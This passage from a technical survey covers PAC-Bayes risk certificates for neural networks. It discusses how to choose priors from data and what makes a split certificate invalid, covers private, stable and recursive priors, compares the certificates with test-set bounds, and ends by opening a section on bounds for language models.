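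A wider prior would reduce the penalty for moving the posterior's mean away from the prior's. But the posterior starts with the prior's width, and networks drawn from a wide Gaussian make more errors. Narrowing only the posterior adds a separate penalty for every weight. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried prior standard deviations from 0.005 to 0.1 and kept the one with the best certificate.

They also tested giving the KL divergence less weight in training. With the KL term multiplied by 0.1, the 15-layer network with a prior learned from 70% of the data reached a test error of 14.1%, but its certificate was 55.7%. The square-root objective, by contrast, kept the posterior so close to the prior on CIFAR-10 that its certificates were lower than those of the quadratic objective in all six comparisons, even though it made more errors on the training data each time.

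A follow-up study, *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2021), found that the posterior moved even less from the prior. It trained priors on half of the data from six datasets and reported the divergence per certification example. The total divergence comes to about 0.6 nats for MNIST and about a thousandth of a nat for Mammography, a medical dataset. Such a posterior is nearly identical to the prior, so its certificate mostly measures how good the prior was.

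This also explains how the certificate depends on the split. A larger share for the prior gives a better predictor, but it leaves fewer examples to certify it. These are the certificates from the follow-up study for three of its datasets:

| Share of training data used for the prior | Spambase (3,700 training examples) | Bioresponse (3,000) | MNIST (60,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.5% | 53.1% | 32.1% |
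| 10% | 21.3% | 34.4% | 8.2% |
| 25% | 19.7% | 31.4% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 12.7% | 29.1% | 3.0% |
| 75% | 14.4% | 30.5% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 18.2% | 34.5% | 2.6% |

On MNIST, the remaining 10% is 6,000 images, enough for a fairly tight certificate. On Spambase, it is fewer than 400 emails, and the certificate is 18.2% although the Gibbs predictor's test error is only 6.2%. The next section discusses methods that use all the examples, including those used to choose the prior, to compute the certificate.

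### What makes a split certificate invalid

The developers may tune the posterior on the certification sample, but not the prior. If they try several prior variances and report the best certificate, the prior depends on the certification sample, and the stated confidence is too high. The same problem arises if they choose the prior's stopping time, the dropout rate used to train it, or the architecture this way. The architecture matters because it determines which predictors the prior can contain.

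A union bound repairs this if the developers fixed the list of options in advance. Dziugaite and colleagues tried 12 prior variances, which adds ln 12, or 2.5 nats. They also chose the prior's stopping time from a fixed list to bring its weights as close as possible to the posterior's, and they included the correction needed to keep the bound valid. In a separate experiment, they set each weight's prior variance to the best value for the finished posterior. They state that the results are not valid bounds and used them only to see how much a better variance could help. At the best splits, the better variance helped very little.

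The correction for choosing among several settings barely changes the certificate when the sample is large. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues point out that even 42 million combinations of settings would add only 17.6 nats, which is then divided by 30,000 examples. With an empirical risk of 1.3% and a divergence of 3 nats, that raises the certificate from 1.6% to 1.8%. The correction can matter more on small datasets. In *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried using 50% to 80% of the data for the prior and kept the best certificate, on datasets cut to as few as 75 examples. If they compared four percentages, the correction is ln 4, or 1.4 nats. For 37 certification examples without errors and a divergence of zero, the certificate would rise from 15% to 19%.

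No useful correction exists for choosing which examples go into the prior after seeing the results. A developer who moved every misclassified example to the prior's side would have a certification sample without errors. A union bound over all the ways to divide n examples in half would add almost 0.69 nats per example, or about 1.4 per certification example. Parrado-Hernández and colleagues warn that one can't optimize this selection. Developers can avoid many of these corrections by tuning the prior on its own share of the data. In the follow-up study, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used 5% of the prior's examples to decide when to stop training the prior, which improved the certificate on four of the six datasets.

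Preprocessing can also leak information about the certification sample into the prior. Dziugaite and colleagues standardized the CIFAR-10 images using statistics from the whole training set, which includes that sample. Averages over so many images can hardly have affected the result, but strictly speaking they make the prior depend on the certification sample. Computing the statistics only from the examples used to choose the prior avoids the problem.

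Duplicates across the split are more dangerous, because a network may have memorized them. Suppose a predictor misclassifies 5% of new images. If 20% of the 30,000 certification images are copies of images used to train the prior, and the predictor classifies all the copies correctly, its empirical risk is about 4%. With a divergence of zero, the 95% certificate is 4.5%, below the true risk of 5%. Near-copies, such as neighbouring frames of a video, can have the same effect.

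Repeated examples do not invalidate the bound if they repeat only because users often send the same short message. Independent draws will contain that message many times, and a predictor that has memorized it will also be right about it in use. The bound fails when the copies come from how someone assembled the dataset, because the examples used to compute the bound are then not independent of those used to choose the prior. Developers therefore need to remove such copies before splitting the data, or keep each group of related examples on one side of the split.

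## Can data shape the prior and still count towards the certificate?

When developers split their data, the examples that shape the prior don't count towards the bound. Several methods are designed to count those examples too, but each has another drawback.

### Priors that depend on the distribution

A prior may depend on the unknown distribution that the sample comes from, as the oracle prior in the previous section does. Developers can't write such a prior down, but they can use it in a proof if they can bound the posterior's KL divergence from it.

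Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor did this in 2013 for the Gibbs posterior. Their prior starts from the same fixed distribution but multiplies it by e^(−λ·R(h)) instead of e^(−λ·r(h)). When one adds the KL divergences in both directions, everything cancels except the gaps between the two risks:

KL(ρ‖π) + KL(π‖ρ) = λ·(R(ρ) − r(ρ)) + λ·(r(π) − R(π))

The PAC-Bayes bound limits both gaps. Its limit on the first gap contains KL(ρ‖π) again, and solving for the divergence gives

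KL(ρ‖π) ≤ λ·√(2L/n) + λ²/2n, where L = ln(2√n/δ)

Every term on the right-hand side is known. With 60,000 examples, 95% confidence and λ = 10,000, the limit is 1,008 nats, so a Gibbs posterior that makes no training errors has a certificate of 1.7%. Raising λ to 60,000 raises the limit to 31,050 nats and the certificate to 40%.

This limit is weak because it is the same for every data distribution, including one with random labels. Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, trained networks on MNIST at different values of λ. With random labels, the networks began to overfit heavily once λ approached the number of training examples, so any bound that also covers random labels has to be loose at those values of λ and above. With the true labels, the gap between training and test error eventually shrank again as λ increased, but the bound kept growing.

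Catoni's older technique, called localisation, keeps a KL term that can differ between easy and hard data. According to the *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (2014), a Gibbs prior built on the true risk is easier to handle than the oracle prior. Catoni starts from such a prior, with weights proportional to e^(−β·R(h)), and then replaces it in the bound with one that the developers can define from the sample, with weights proportional to e^(−β·r(h)). Call this second prior π_β. The replacement adds β times the unknown gap R(ρ) − r(ρ) to the KL divergence, and one can move this term to the left-hand side. For Catoni's simple bound, with β smaller than λ, the result is

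R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + ( KL(ρ‖π_β) + ln(2/δ) + β·√(ln(2/δ)/2n) + λ²/8n ) / (λ − β)

The prior in this formula uses the whole sample, and n is still the full sample size, but the bound divides by λ − β instead of λ. At β = λ/2, each nat of remaining divergence adds twice as much to the bound. KL(ρ‖π_β) also contains the normalizing constant of a Gibbs posterior, which is intractable for a neural network. Alquier wrote in 2021 that he knew of no application of the technique to neural networks.

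### Private and stable priors

Another approach is to let the prior depend on the whole sample, but very little on any single example. A randomized procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. Dziugaite and Roy proved that if such a procedure chooses the prior π_S from the sample, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors,

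kl(r(ρ)‖R(ρ)) ≤ ( KL(ρ‖π_S) + ln(4√n/δ) ) / n + ε²/2 + ε·√( ln(4/δ) / 2n )

The two terms with ε come from a result by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. Let k be n times the sum of these two terms. When a private procedure chooses the prior, the probability that the sample is misleading for that prior is at most e^k times what it would be with an independent prior, plus a small remainder. To compensate, one has to prove the ordinary bound with a failure probability e^k times smaller, which adds k nats.

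The penalty depends heavily on ε. In the previous section, with 60,000 images, an empirical risk of 3%, a divergence of 50 nats and 95% confidence, a prior trained on half of the images gave a certificate of 4.2%.

| ε | Nats added | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 3.9% |
| 0.1 | 337 | 5.4% |
| 1 | 30,363 | 47% |

The comparison makes small values of ε look better than they are, because a more private prior depends less on the data and is usually further from the posterior. One way to build a private prior is to draw a single model from a Gibbs posterior and centre the prior on it. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the draw has ε = 2λ/n, so ε = 0.01 requires a λ of only 300. A cruder version of the theorem, in *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound* (2017), adds about 2ε², four times the leading term above.

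Drawing exactly from a Gibbs posterior over neural networks is also intractable. Dziugaite and Roy used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to each step of SGD so that the weights gradually approach such a draw. After finitely many steps, the weights may not have the privacy guarantee of an exact draw. Dziugaite and Roy proved that a Gaussian prior with variance σ² may still have a non-private centre if, with probability at least 1 − δ′, this centre lies within a squared distance C of a private one. The KL divergence then increases by C/(2σ²) plus √C/σ times the average distance, in units of σ, between the posterior's draws and the non-private centre. The bound's confidence falls from 1 − δ to 1 − δ − δ′.

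In their experiments, Dziugaite and Roy couldn't measure C. They assumed that the dynamics had come close enough, and checked that no bound fell below the error on held-out data. They acknowledge that the bounds may have been loose enough to hide a failure of this assumption, so the figures below are not strict certificates. For MNIST, they chose the prior with λ = 1,000, which added about one percentage point for privacy, and then increased λ for the posterior:

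| λ for the posterior | Test error | Bound with private prior | Bound of Lever and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 12% | 21% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 7% | 35% | vacuous |
| 100,000 | 6% | 65% | vacuous |

The private prior gives a useful bound at higher λ because the KL term still depends on the data. But the bound gets worse as the predictor improves, partly because the KL divergence becomes harder to estimate.

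Privacy is one way to control a prior's dependence on the sample. Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, show that most of the standard proof works for any data-dependent prior. Independence is needed only where the proof swaps the average over samples with the average over the prior. Anyone who can bound the combined average in some other way gets a valid theorem. They do this for a prior π_S with weights proportional to e^(−β·r(h)), using the fact that one example changes these weights only slightly:

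R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + ( KL(ρ‖π_S) + 2·(1 + 2β/√n) + ln((1 + √e)/δ) ) / √n

The bound needs no private mechanism, but it divides the KL divergence by √n instead of n. With 60,000 examples, β = 1,000 and 95% confidence, the certificate is at least 9 percentage points above the empirical risk, and a KL divergence of 50 nats adds another 20 points.

Private priors still require independent examples. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) points out that in a bandit problem, where a learner sees the reward only for the action it takes, the private bound holds only if a single fixed policy collected all the data.

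*Certifying Deep Network Risks and Individual Predictions with PAC-Bayes Loss* (NeurIPS 2025) also avoids splitting the data. It proposes a localised prior that is "softly concentrated" near the parameters that ordinary training favours. Its abstract reports bounds that are typically within three percentage points of the test error at ImageNet scale. The theory uses neural tangent kernel assumptions, under which a very wide network stays near its starting weights during training and behaves almost like a linear model. These assumptions don't by themselves make the prior independent of the sample. The ordinary theorem applies if the developers find the favoured region from the starting weights or from other data, but they need a correction like the ones above if they find it by training on the certification sample. The abstract doesn't specify which method is used, so its figures alone don't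 establish that a valid certificate can be this tight without a split.

### Recursive PAC-Bayes

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, keep the split but also use the prior's examples in the certificate. They write the posterior's risk as

R(ρ) = [ R(ρ) − γ·R(π) ] + γ·R(π)

with γ usually between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the posterior's excess loss over a scaled-down version of the prior's loss.

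Suppose the developers train π on the first part of the data, S₁, starting from a data-free prior π₀. Relative to π₀, π is a posterior and may depend on the data, so the developers can bound R(π) using all n examples, including S₁, with KL(π‖π₀) as the penalty. For the excess loss, π acts as the prior, so they can use only the second part, S₂. They must also choose γ without looking at S₂, or fix a list of values in advance and apply a union bound. If each of the two bounds fails with probability at most δ/2, their sum is a certificate with confidence 1 − δ.

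An earlier method by Mhammedi, Grünwald and Guedj also used an excess loss, but measured it against a single reference predictor trained on S₁. It then bounded both the excess loss and the reference predictor's loss using only S₂.

The excess loss needs a different inequality from the usual kl bound. On each example, it is the loss of a model h drawn from ρ minus γ times the loss of a model h′ drawn from π. It has four possible values: −γ if only h′ is wrong, 0 if both are right, 1 − γ if both are wrong, and 1 if only h is wrong. When the two models usually agree, most values are 0 or 1 − γ and the variance is small. The usual kl bound requires values between 0 and 1, so the excess loss would have to be rescaled. For γ = 1/2, rescaling turns an average excess loss of 0 into 1/3, and the bound is then as loose as for a classifier with an error rate of 1/3.

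In their split-kl inequality, Wu and colleagues instead break the excess loss into three yes-or-no questions, asking whether it is at least 0, at least 1 − γ and at least 1. They apply the kl bound to the frequency of yes answers to each question, add the results with weights γ, 1 − γ and γ, then subtract γ. In many cases the first answer is nearly always yes and the last nearly always no, and the kl bound is tight for frequencies near 0 or 1.

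Their two-stage MNIST experiment shows how the parts fit together, with γ = 1/2 and 96.5% confidence:

| Term | Data for training | Data for the bound | KL divergence | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of π | S₁, 30,000 images | all 60,000 images | 1,440 nats from π₀ | 37.0% |
| Excess loss of ρ | S₂, 30,000 images | S₂, 30,000 images | 720 nats from π | 13.6% |

The certificate is 13.6% + ½ × 37.0%, or 32.1%. The observed excess loss was only 1.3%. The split-kl inequality gives a tighter bound on the excess than the ordinary kl inequality does. For example, suppose that the posterior's and prior's models were both wrong on 10% of the images, the posterior's alone on another 4%, and the prior's alone on another 15.4%, which gives the same excess. With 720 nats, the split-kl bound on the excess is 12.0%, and the ordinary kl bound after rescaling is 17.6%.

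The developers can repeat the procedure by splitting S₁ again and bounding R(π) in the same way. With T parts, the t-th distribution may depend on parts 1 to t, and the developers bound its excess loss on parts t to T. The early distributions are poor and far from their priors, but each later stage multiplies their contribution to the final bound by γ. With eight stages, the first part had 469 images and the last had 30,000. The first-stage bound was 61.2%, but it added only half a percentage point to the final certificate.

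Wu and colleagues compared the method with three baselines on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, training every predictor with the same settings on each dataset. The table gives averages over five runs:

| Method | MNIST certificate | MNIST test error | Fashion-MNIST certificate | Fashion-MNIST test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-free prior | 45.7% | 33.5% | 46.4% | 38.4% |
| Prior from half the data | 40.8% | 37.1% | 44.0% | 41.3% |
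| The same, with excess loss over one reference network | 19.2% | 15.1% | 34.2% | 28.5% |
| Recursive, 2 stages | 32.1% | 13.9% | 40.4% | 26.6% |
| Recursive, 4 stages | 20.3% | 10.9% | 29.3% | 21.3% |
| Recursive, 8 stages | 15.8% | 9.7% | 24.2% | 19.2% |

The improvement is large, but the baselines are weak. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had certified a similar fully connected network at 2.8% with a prior trained on half of MNIST. Wu and colleagues trained their prior by minimizing a PAC-Bayes bound, which kept it close to random weights and left it inaccurate. An inaccurate prior is hard to avoid with recursion, because a useful bound on R(π) requires a small divergence from π₀. In a simple split, developers can train the prior freely, because its divergence from π₀ doesn't appear in the bound.

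The reported figures suggest that the better certificates came from better training rather than from the recursive bound. The seventh distribution in the eight-stage run is independent of the last 30,000 images, so it is a valid prior for an ordinary split bound. The final posterior was only about 18 nats from it and had a training error of 10.1%. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound on those 30,000 images would be about 12%, compared with 15.8% for the recursive bound. For two stages, the same calculation gives about 24%, compared with 32.1%. Both results are close to what the recursive formula gives at γ = 0, where the prior's risk drops out. Wu and colleagues used γ = 1/2 throughout and mention choosing γ as further work.

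Keeping the earlier data should matter more when the last part is small, because an ordinary split bound is then loose. This could happen when data arrive in batches whose sizes the developers can't choose. Wu and colleagues suggested this setting but did not test it.

### Certificates for control policies

In *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025), Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues applied the recursive method to simulated robots. An actor-critic algorithm trains an actor network to choose actions and critic networks to estimate how much reward will follow. The tasks were Ant, Half-Cheetah, Hopper, Humanoid and Walker2d, in which a body learns to move in the MuJoCo physics simulator. For each task, they trained five policies from different random seeds and froze them at three levels of skill. They then ran each frozen policy for 100 episodes to fit and certify a predictor,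 and for another 100 to test it.

The certificate covers the error of this predictor, a separate network that estimates the policy's return (the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting less). It does not cover the policy's rate of failure. The loss is the predictor's squared error, normalized by the largest return observed. A robot that always falls over in the same way could therefore have a very low certified loss, because its return is easy to predict.

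For the most skilled policies, these are the averages over the five seeds in each task:

| Task | Data-free prior | Simple split | Recursive, 6 stages | Test error, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.115 | 0.060 | 0.074 | 0.041 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.115 | 0.049 | 0.066 | 0.039 |
| Hopper | 0.188 | 0.117 | 0.116 | 0.054 |
| Humanoid | 0.247 | 0.206 | 0.244 | 0.089 |
| Walker2d | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.046 |

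Tasdighi and colleagues conclude that deeper recursion generally gives the tightest bounds. Their detailed results for skilled policies don't support this, since the simple split gave a lower bound than six-stage recursion for 20 of the 25 policies. For Ant, the bound on the last excess loss averaged 0.056, slightly below the simple split's 0.060, but the earlier stages added another 0.018. The recursive bounds were also loose for some barely trained policies, including a Hopper policy with a bound of 2.85 and a test error of 0.155.

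The bound also assumes independent examples, but neighbouring states in an episode are similar and their returns share most of the same future rewards. Tasdighi and colleagues kept only every third or fifth state, depending on the task. This reduces the dependence but doesn't remove it, so the stated confidence of 96.5% doesn't follow from the theorem. Whole episodes of a frozen policy are independent if each starts from a fresh random state. But a simple split would then leave only 50 examples for the certificate, so even a perfect predictor with zero divergence couldn't be certified below about 12% of the maximum loss.

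## Is a PAC-Bayes certificate tighter than a test-set bound?

Developers who have trained a prior on part of their data could deploy the network at its centre without further training. They did not train that network on the rest of the data, so they can use the rest to compute an ordinary test-set bound on its risk. Training a posterior on the remaining examples is worthwhile only if it gives a lower certificate, a better predictor or some other benefit.

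### One network under three bounds

Suppose the prior puts all its weight on one network and the developers keep it as the posterior. The KL divergence is then zero, and the PAC-Bayes-kl bound becomes

kl(r‖R) ≤ ( ln(1/δ) + ln(2√n) ) / n

The kl test-set bound is the same except that it lacks the term ln(2√n). The table compares the two with the exact binomial bound, all at 90% confidence:

| Errors on the sample | Exact test-set bound | kl test-set bound | PAC-Bayes-kl bound |
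|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 18 | 19.9% | 24.4% | 34.7% |
| 300 in 30,000 | 1.08% | 1.13% | 1.25% |

With 30,000 examples, the extra term adds about a tenth of a percentage point. With 18, it adds ten points.

Langford asked in 2002 whether the ln(2√n) term is necessary, and Foong and colleagues could not settle the question in 2021. However, their result on other convex functions, mentioned earlier, shows that whichever function the developers choose in place of the kl, the average certificate is no lower than the one from the kl form without that term. When the posterior equals the prior, this lower limit is the kl test-set bound in the middle column. The exact bound is lower still, so no bound of this family can match it in every case.

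With the same examples and confidence level, a PAC-Bayes certificate can therefore be tighter than the kl test-set bound only if the posterior makes fewer errors on the certification sample than the prior's network does. If the prior's network errs on 5% of 30,000 examples, its test-set bound at 95% confidence is 5.3%. To match this bound, a posterior with a KL divergence of 5 nats from the prior must have an empirical risk of 4.6%. The required risk falls to 4.0% at 50 nats and 1.7% at 500 nats.

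### Fourteen published certificates

Picard-Weibel and colleagues checked whether published posteriors improve that much. They took fourteen certificates with learned priors, eight from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues and six from the follow-up study on six datasets. For each one, they estimated the certificate that the developers would have obtained by testing the prior's central network on the certification sample. They used the kl test-set bound, at the same 96.5% confidence as the originals. These are seven of the fourteen pairs:

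| Task | PAC-Bayes certificate | Test-set bound |
|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 14.0% | 9.4% |
| Bioresponse | 31.8% | 29.1% |
| Electricity | 22.3% | 22.9% |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 2.79% | 2.24% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 1.55% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, prior from 50% of the data | 29.0% | 25.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, prior from 70% of the data | 16.7% | 15.6% |

The test-set bound was lower in thirteen cases, by 0.2 to 4.6 percentage points. Picard-Weibel and colleagues conclude that PAC-Bayes looks like "an unduly complex way to get test bounds" in such experiments.

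The comparison probably favours the test-set bound. The original studies don't report the error of the prior's network on the certification sample, so Picard-Weibel and colleagues used its error on the separate test set, which may be lower. For example, the convolutional Gibbs predictor for MNIST erred on 1.04% of the test images but had an empirical risk of 1.27%. For the 15-layer CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 14.8% and 15.5%. If the prior's network did no better on the certification sample than the Gibbs predictor, the test-set bounds would be 1.44% and 16.3%, still below the PAC-Bayes certificates but by much less than in the table. The comparison also assumes 30,000 or 18,000 certification images for CIFAR-10, where the original experiments had 25,000 or 15,000. Correcting this raises the last figure in the table from 15.6% to about 15.7% and changes none of the conclusions.

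Other choices favour PAC-Bayes. The exact binomial bound would have been slightly lower than the kl bound. More importantly, the comparison keeps a split that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues chose for PAC-Bayes, with 30% to 50% of the data in the certification sample. A developer who only wanted a test set would hold back far less. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also trained the 15-layer network in the ordinary way on 47,500 of the 50,000 images, and its test error was 14.1%. If the other 2,500 images had been an untouched test set with the same error rate, the certificate would have been 16.0%. That is lower than the PAC-Bayes certificate, and it would apply to a single network that is more accurate than the Gibbs predictor. (In reality, they used those 2,500 images to tune the training settings, so they could not have claimed this certificate.)

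Electricity, a two-class dataset of 45,000 examples, is the one exception. The posterior improved on the prior, with a test error of 21.4% for the Gibbs predictor against 22.1% for the prior's network, at a divergence of only about 1 nat. But the prior could have been better. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used a small validation set to decide when to stop training it, its error fell to 20.5% and the PAC-Bayes certificate to 22.1%. A test-set bound for this better prior would be about 21.3%, which is lower than the certificate, so Electricity is no longer an exception.

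All fourteen cases come from one research group and one method, Gaussian priors trained on a split.

### Very small samples

Every certification sample in that comparison had at least 1,500 examples. PAC-Bayes should be more competitive when holding back data does more harm, and Foong and colleagues tested how competitive it could be. Each task was to label points on a line between −2 and 2 after seeing 30 or 60 labelled examples. The correct label was the sign of a smooth random function, which differed between tasks.

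Foong and colleagues generated 80,000 tasks and used them to train a separate learning algorithm for each kind of bound. Each algorithm was a neural network that read a dataset and produced a classifier or a posterior. For PAC-Bayes, it also produced a prior from part of the examples. Training minimized the average bound, so each algorithm could adapt fully to the tasks. They then computed the bounds at 90% confidence on 1,024 new tasks, varying the share of examples used for the prior or for training up to 80%. They didn't correct for picking the best share, because they wanted to compare the bounds fairly, not to issue certificates.

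The PAC-Bayes-kl bound was the loosest. Catoni's bound was tighter because its parameter λ could be tuned on the 80,000 training tasks. With 40% of the examples used for the prior, Catoni's bound was lower than any kl test-set bound. It was also almost identical to the theoretical floor, so a better convex function would hardly have lowered it. But the exact binomial test-set bound, with 40% of the examples for training and 60% for testing, was lower still.

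The classifier with the lowest certificate had roughly double the true risk of the PAC-Bayes predictor. The test-set method trained it on only 12 of the 30 examples, while the PAC-Bayes predictor learned from all of them. A developer who has to guarantee the lowest possible error rate would choose the test-set method here, but one who wants the fewest errors would choose the PAC-Bayes predictor and accept a weaker guarantee.

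The experiment gives PAC-Bayes an unusual advantage, since developers rarely have 80,000 similar tasks from which to learn a prior. It covers only one-dimensional problems, but its result agrees with an older one on ordinary data. According to Foong and colleagues, Langford found in 2005 that test-set bounds were tighter on datasets of about 145 examples.

### What PAC-Bayes offers besides a low number

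The best argument for PAC-Bayes is that developers don't have to withhold any labels from training. The extra examples can improve the predictor noticeably if the training objective lets the posterior move away from the prior. In one CIFAR-10 experiment by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the prior's 13-layer network, trained on half of the data, had a test error of 19.1%. Training on all the data, with the objective based on the bound of Thiemann and colleagues, gave a Gibbs predictor with an error of 17.4%. But its certificate was 27.4%, while the test-set bound for the prior's network was 19.7%, so the developers can't use these bounds to prove that the Gibbs predictor is better.

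A certificate can also guide training and the choice of settings. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues ran more than 600 training runs on a tenth of the MNIST training images, varying the learning rates, the dropout rate, the width of the prior and other settings. Runs with lower certificates generally had lower test errors, although the relation was noisier among the worse runs. They therefore used the certificate to choose settings in later experiments, whereas ordinary training required them to set aside 2,400 MNIST images. Settings that affect the prior still need the union bound described earlier. Training the posterior for many more passes through the data did not cause overfitting, because the KL term kept it near the prior.

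However, the model with the lowest certificate may not be the most accurate. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues acknowledge that, for one of their training objectives, some settings had lower test errors than those chosen by certificate.

### Certifying and explaining

Dziugaite and colleagues agree that a test set is better for certification. They write that anyone who only wants the tightest bound on a classifier's risk should use most of any extra data to train a better classifier and hold out a small fraction to estimate its error. They are interested in PAC-Bayes as a way to understand why learning algorithms generalize. They consider a test-set bound useless for this because it "merely certifies that a learned classifier generalizes". A PAC-Bayes bound depends on properties of the data and the algorithm, such as how well the first part of the training data predicts the final weights, so it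 might show which of these properties matter.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues doubt that bounds with learned priors explain generalization. Such a bound is tight only if the prior's network already does well on new data, and the bound doesn't explain why it does. Their example comes from the CIFAR-10 experiments of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. Going from 9 to 13 layers reduced the KL divergence per certification example from 0.0089 to 0.0042 nats, even though it increased the number of weights from 6 million to about 10 million. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues suggested that training changes the weights less in a higher-dimensional space. Picard-Weibel and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. The larger network's prior was already better, with a test error of 19.1% instead of 25.2%, so moving the posterior away from it could improve it less. On this account, the small divergence results from good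 generalization and so can't explain it.

This dispute matters little to a developer deciding whether to release a filter, because a valid test-set bound is just as good a guarantee even if nobody knows why the filter works. Priors that use no data give the loosest certificates, but they are more informative for research on generalization because the bound then has to account for everything the network learned.

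### The cost of reusing a test set

A test-set bound is tightest when the test set is used to evaluate only one model, but choosing among k models fixed in advance adds a ln k term that loosens the bound only slightly. For a model with 1% errors on 30,000 test examples, having been chosen as the best of 1,000 raises the kl certificate at 95% confidence from 1.15% to 1.28%. A PAC-Bayes bound gives a looser certificate of 1.36%. With equal prior weight on the 1,000 models, the KL divergence for selecting any one of them is also ln 1,000, and the bound adds a further ln(2√n).

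Reusing a test set loosens the certificate considerably when developers design each new model after seeing the scores of the earlier ones. The list of models is then not fixed in advance, but developers can apply a union bound to every model they might have designed. Suppose they test 20 models in turn. Each score can take 30,001 values, so the first 19 scores could have led to up to 30,001¹⁹ different final models. Allowing for all of them adds 196 nats, and the certificate for a model with 1% errors rises to 2.6%.

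The developers can reduce this correction by learning less from each test. If someone else keeps the test set and tells them only whether each model beat a fixed target, there are fewer than 2²⁰ possible models. The correction is then 14 nats and the certificate is 1.4%. This calculation is valid only if the developers learn nothing else about the test examples, so it does not hold if they read the misclassified messages.

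PAC-Bayes has an advantage in this situation because developers can use the certification sample any number of times while they improve the posterior. At the same empirical risk, a posterior within about 190 nats of a fixed prior would have a lower certificate than the model whose developers saw 19 exact scores. But a fresh test set may give a lower certificate than either. If the final model errs on 1% of 3,000 new examples, its certificate is 1.5%.

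### Which certificate to choose

A test set is the better choice if developers can spare a few thousand labelled examples. Suppose they hold back 5,000 of 100,000 labelled messages and train the filter on the rest. If it errs on 5% of the held-back messages, its certificate at 95% confidence is 5.8%. To match this with a PAC-Bayes bound, using a prior trained on half of the data and assuming the same empirical risk, they would have to keep the posterior within 21 nats of the prior, so the Gibbs predictor would learn very little from the second half.

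Developers who have already used the test set to design their models should label new examples for the final test. PAC-Bayes is the better choice when they can't get new labels and can reach a good posterior from a prior they fixed before they tuned on the test set.

With only 60 labelled examples, the choice between the two bounds depends on the prior. Holding back 20 examples for a test set gives a certificate of 13.9% at best and leaves 40 for training. A PAC-Bayes posterior that fits all 60 has a lower certificate if its divergence from a data-free prior is below 3.2 nats, which is possible if the prior puts at least 4% of its weight on predictors that fit all 60. Developers might get such a prior from similar earlier tasks, as Foong and colleagues did. Without one, they have to choose between the lower certificate and a predictor trained on all their data.

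## Can language models and their safety judges be certified?

PAC-Bayes bounds for large language models date from 2023. The early ones bounded a model's error in predicting the next word of a text, and the performance they guaranteed was barely better than guessing. Recent error bounds for narrower tasks, such as deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, are much lower, mainly because developers now start from a pretrained model and count only their changes to it when computing the bound.

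### Bounds on next-token prediction

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its usual loss is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, averaged over a text and measured in bits per token. GPT-2, an early language model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly among them gives a loss of 15.6 bits per token.

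Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, had to solve two problems before they could bound this loss. The tokens of a document depend on one another, so they treated each whole document as one example. The loss also has no upper limit, because a model can give the actual token a probability close to zero. They therefore mixed the model's prediction p with a uniform guess over the V tokens of the vocabulary:

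(1 − α)·p + α/V

No token's probability can then fall below α/V, so the loss is never more than log₂(V/α).

They trained a strongly compressed version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and certified a loss of at most 12.1 bits per token. They also certified an error rate of at most 96.4% for the model's best guess, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text. A GPT-2 trained in the usual way had a validation loss of 4.4 bits, compared with 10.5 for the compressed model, but its bound was 70.8 bits, which is vacuous.

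Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, replaced the number of documents in the bound with the much larger number of tokens. Their bound allows each token to depend on earlier ones. Given the text so far, the difference between a token's actual loss and its expected loss is zero on average. Azuma's inequality limits the sum of such differences, much as Hoeffding's inequality does for independent ones.

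The 1.2 trillion tokens of data were enough to certify whole models, in this case LLaMA2 models that other researchers had compressed to about 2 bits per weight. The version with 7 billion weights was certified to have a loss of at most 4.3 bits per token and a best guess that is wrong at most 47.5% of the time. For the version with 70 billion weights, the bounds were 6.4 bits and 58.3%. The larger model predicts better, but its file is ten times as long, which adds about 20 percentage points to the error bound under the formula, compared with about 6 for the smaller model. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) extends this work to models trained with the best balance of size and data for a given amount of computing. For these models, the guarantees improve with scale.

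The larger sample size comes with a narrower guarantee. The token-level bound limits the expected loss when the next token is redrawn after each context in the sample, but it doesn't limit the loss on new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the bound is still informative, because most contexts allow many different continuations.

Neither kind of bound covers the text a model writes. Evaluators measure the loss by giving the model a human-written passage and checking its next prediction, whereas a chatbot continues its own earlier output. A low loss also doesn't mean the output is true or harmless, since a model that predicts web text well also predicts the insults and false rumours in it. Many sentences have several acceptable next words, so the 47.5% is not a rate of mistakes in the ordinary sense.

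### Counting only the adaptation

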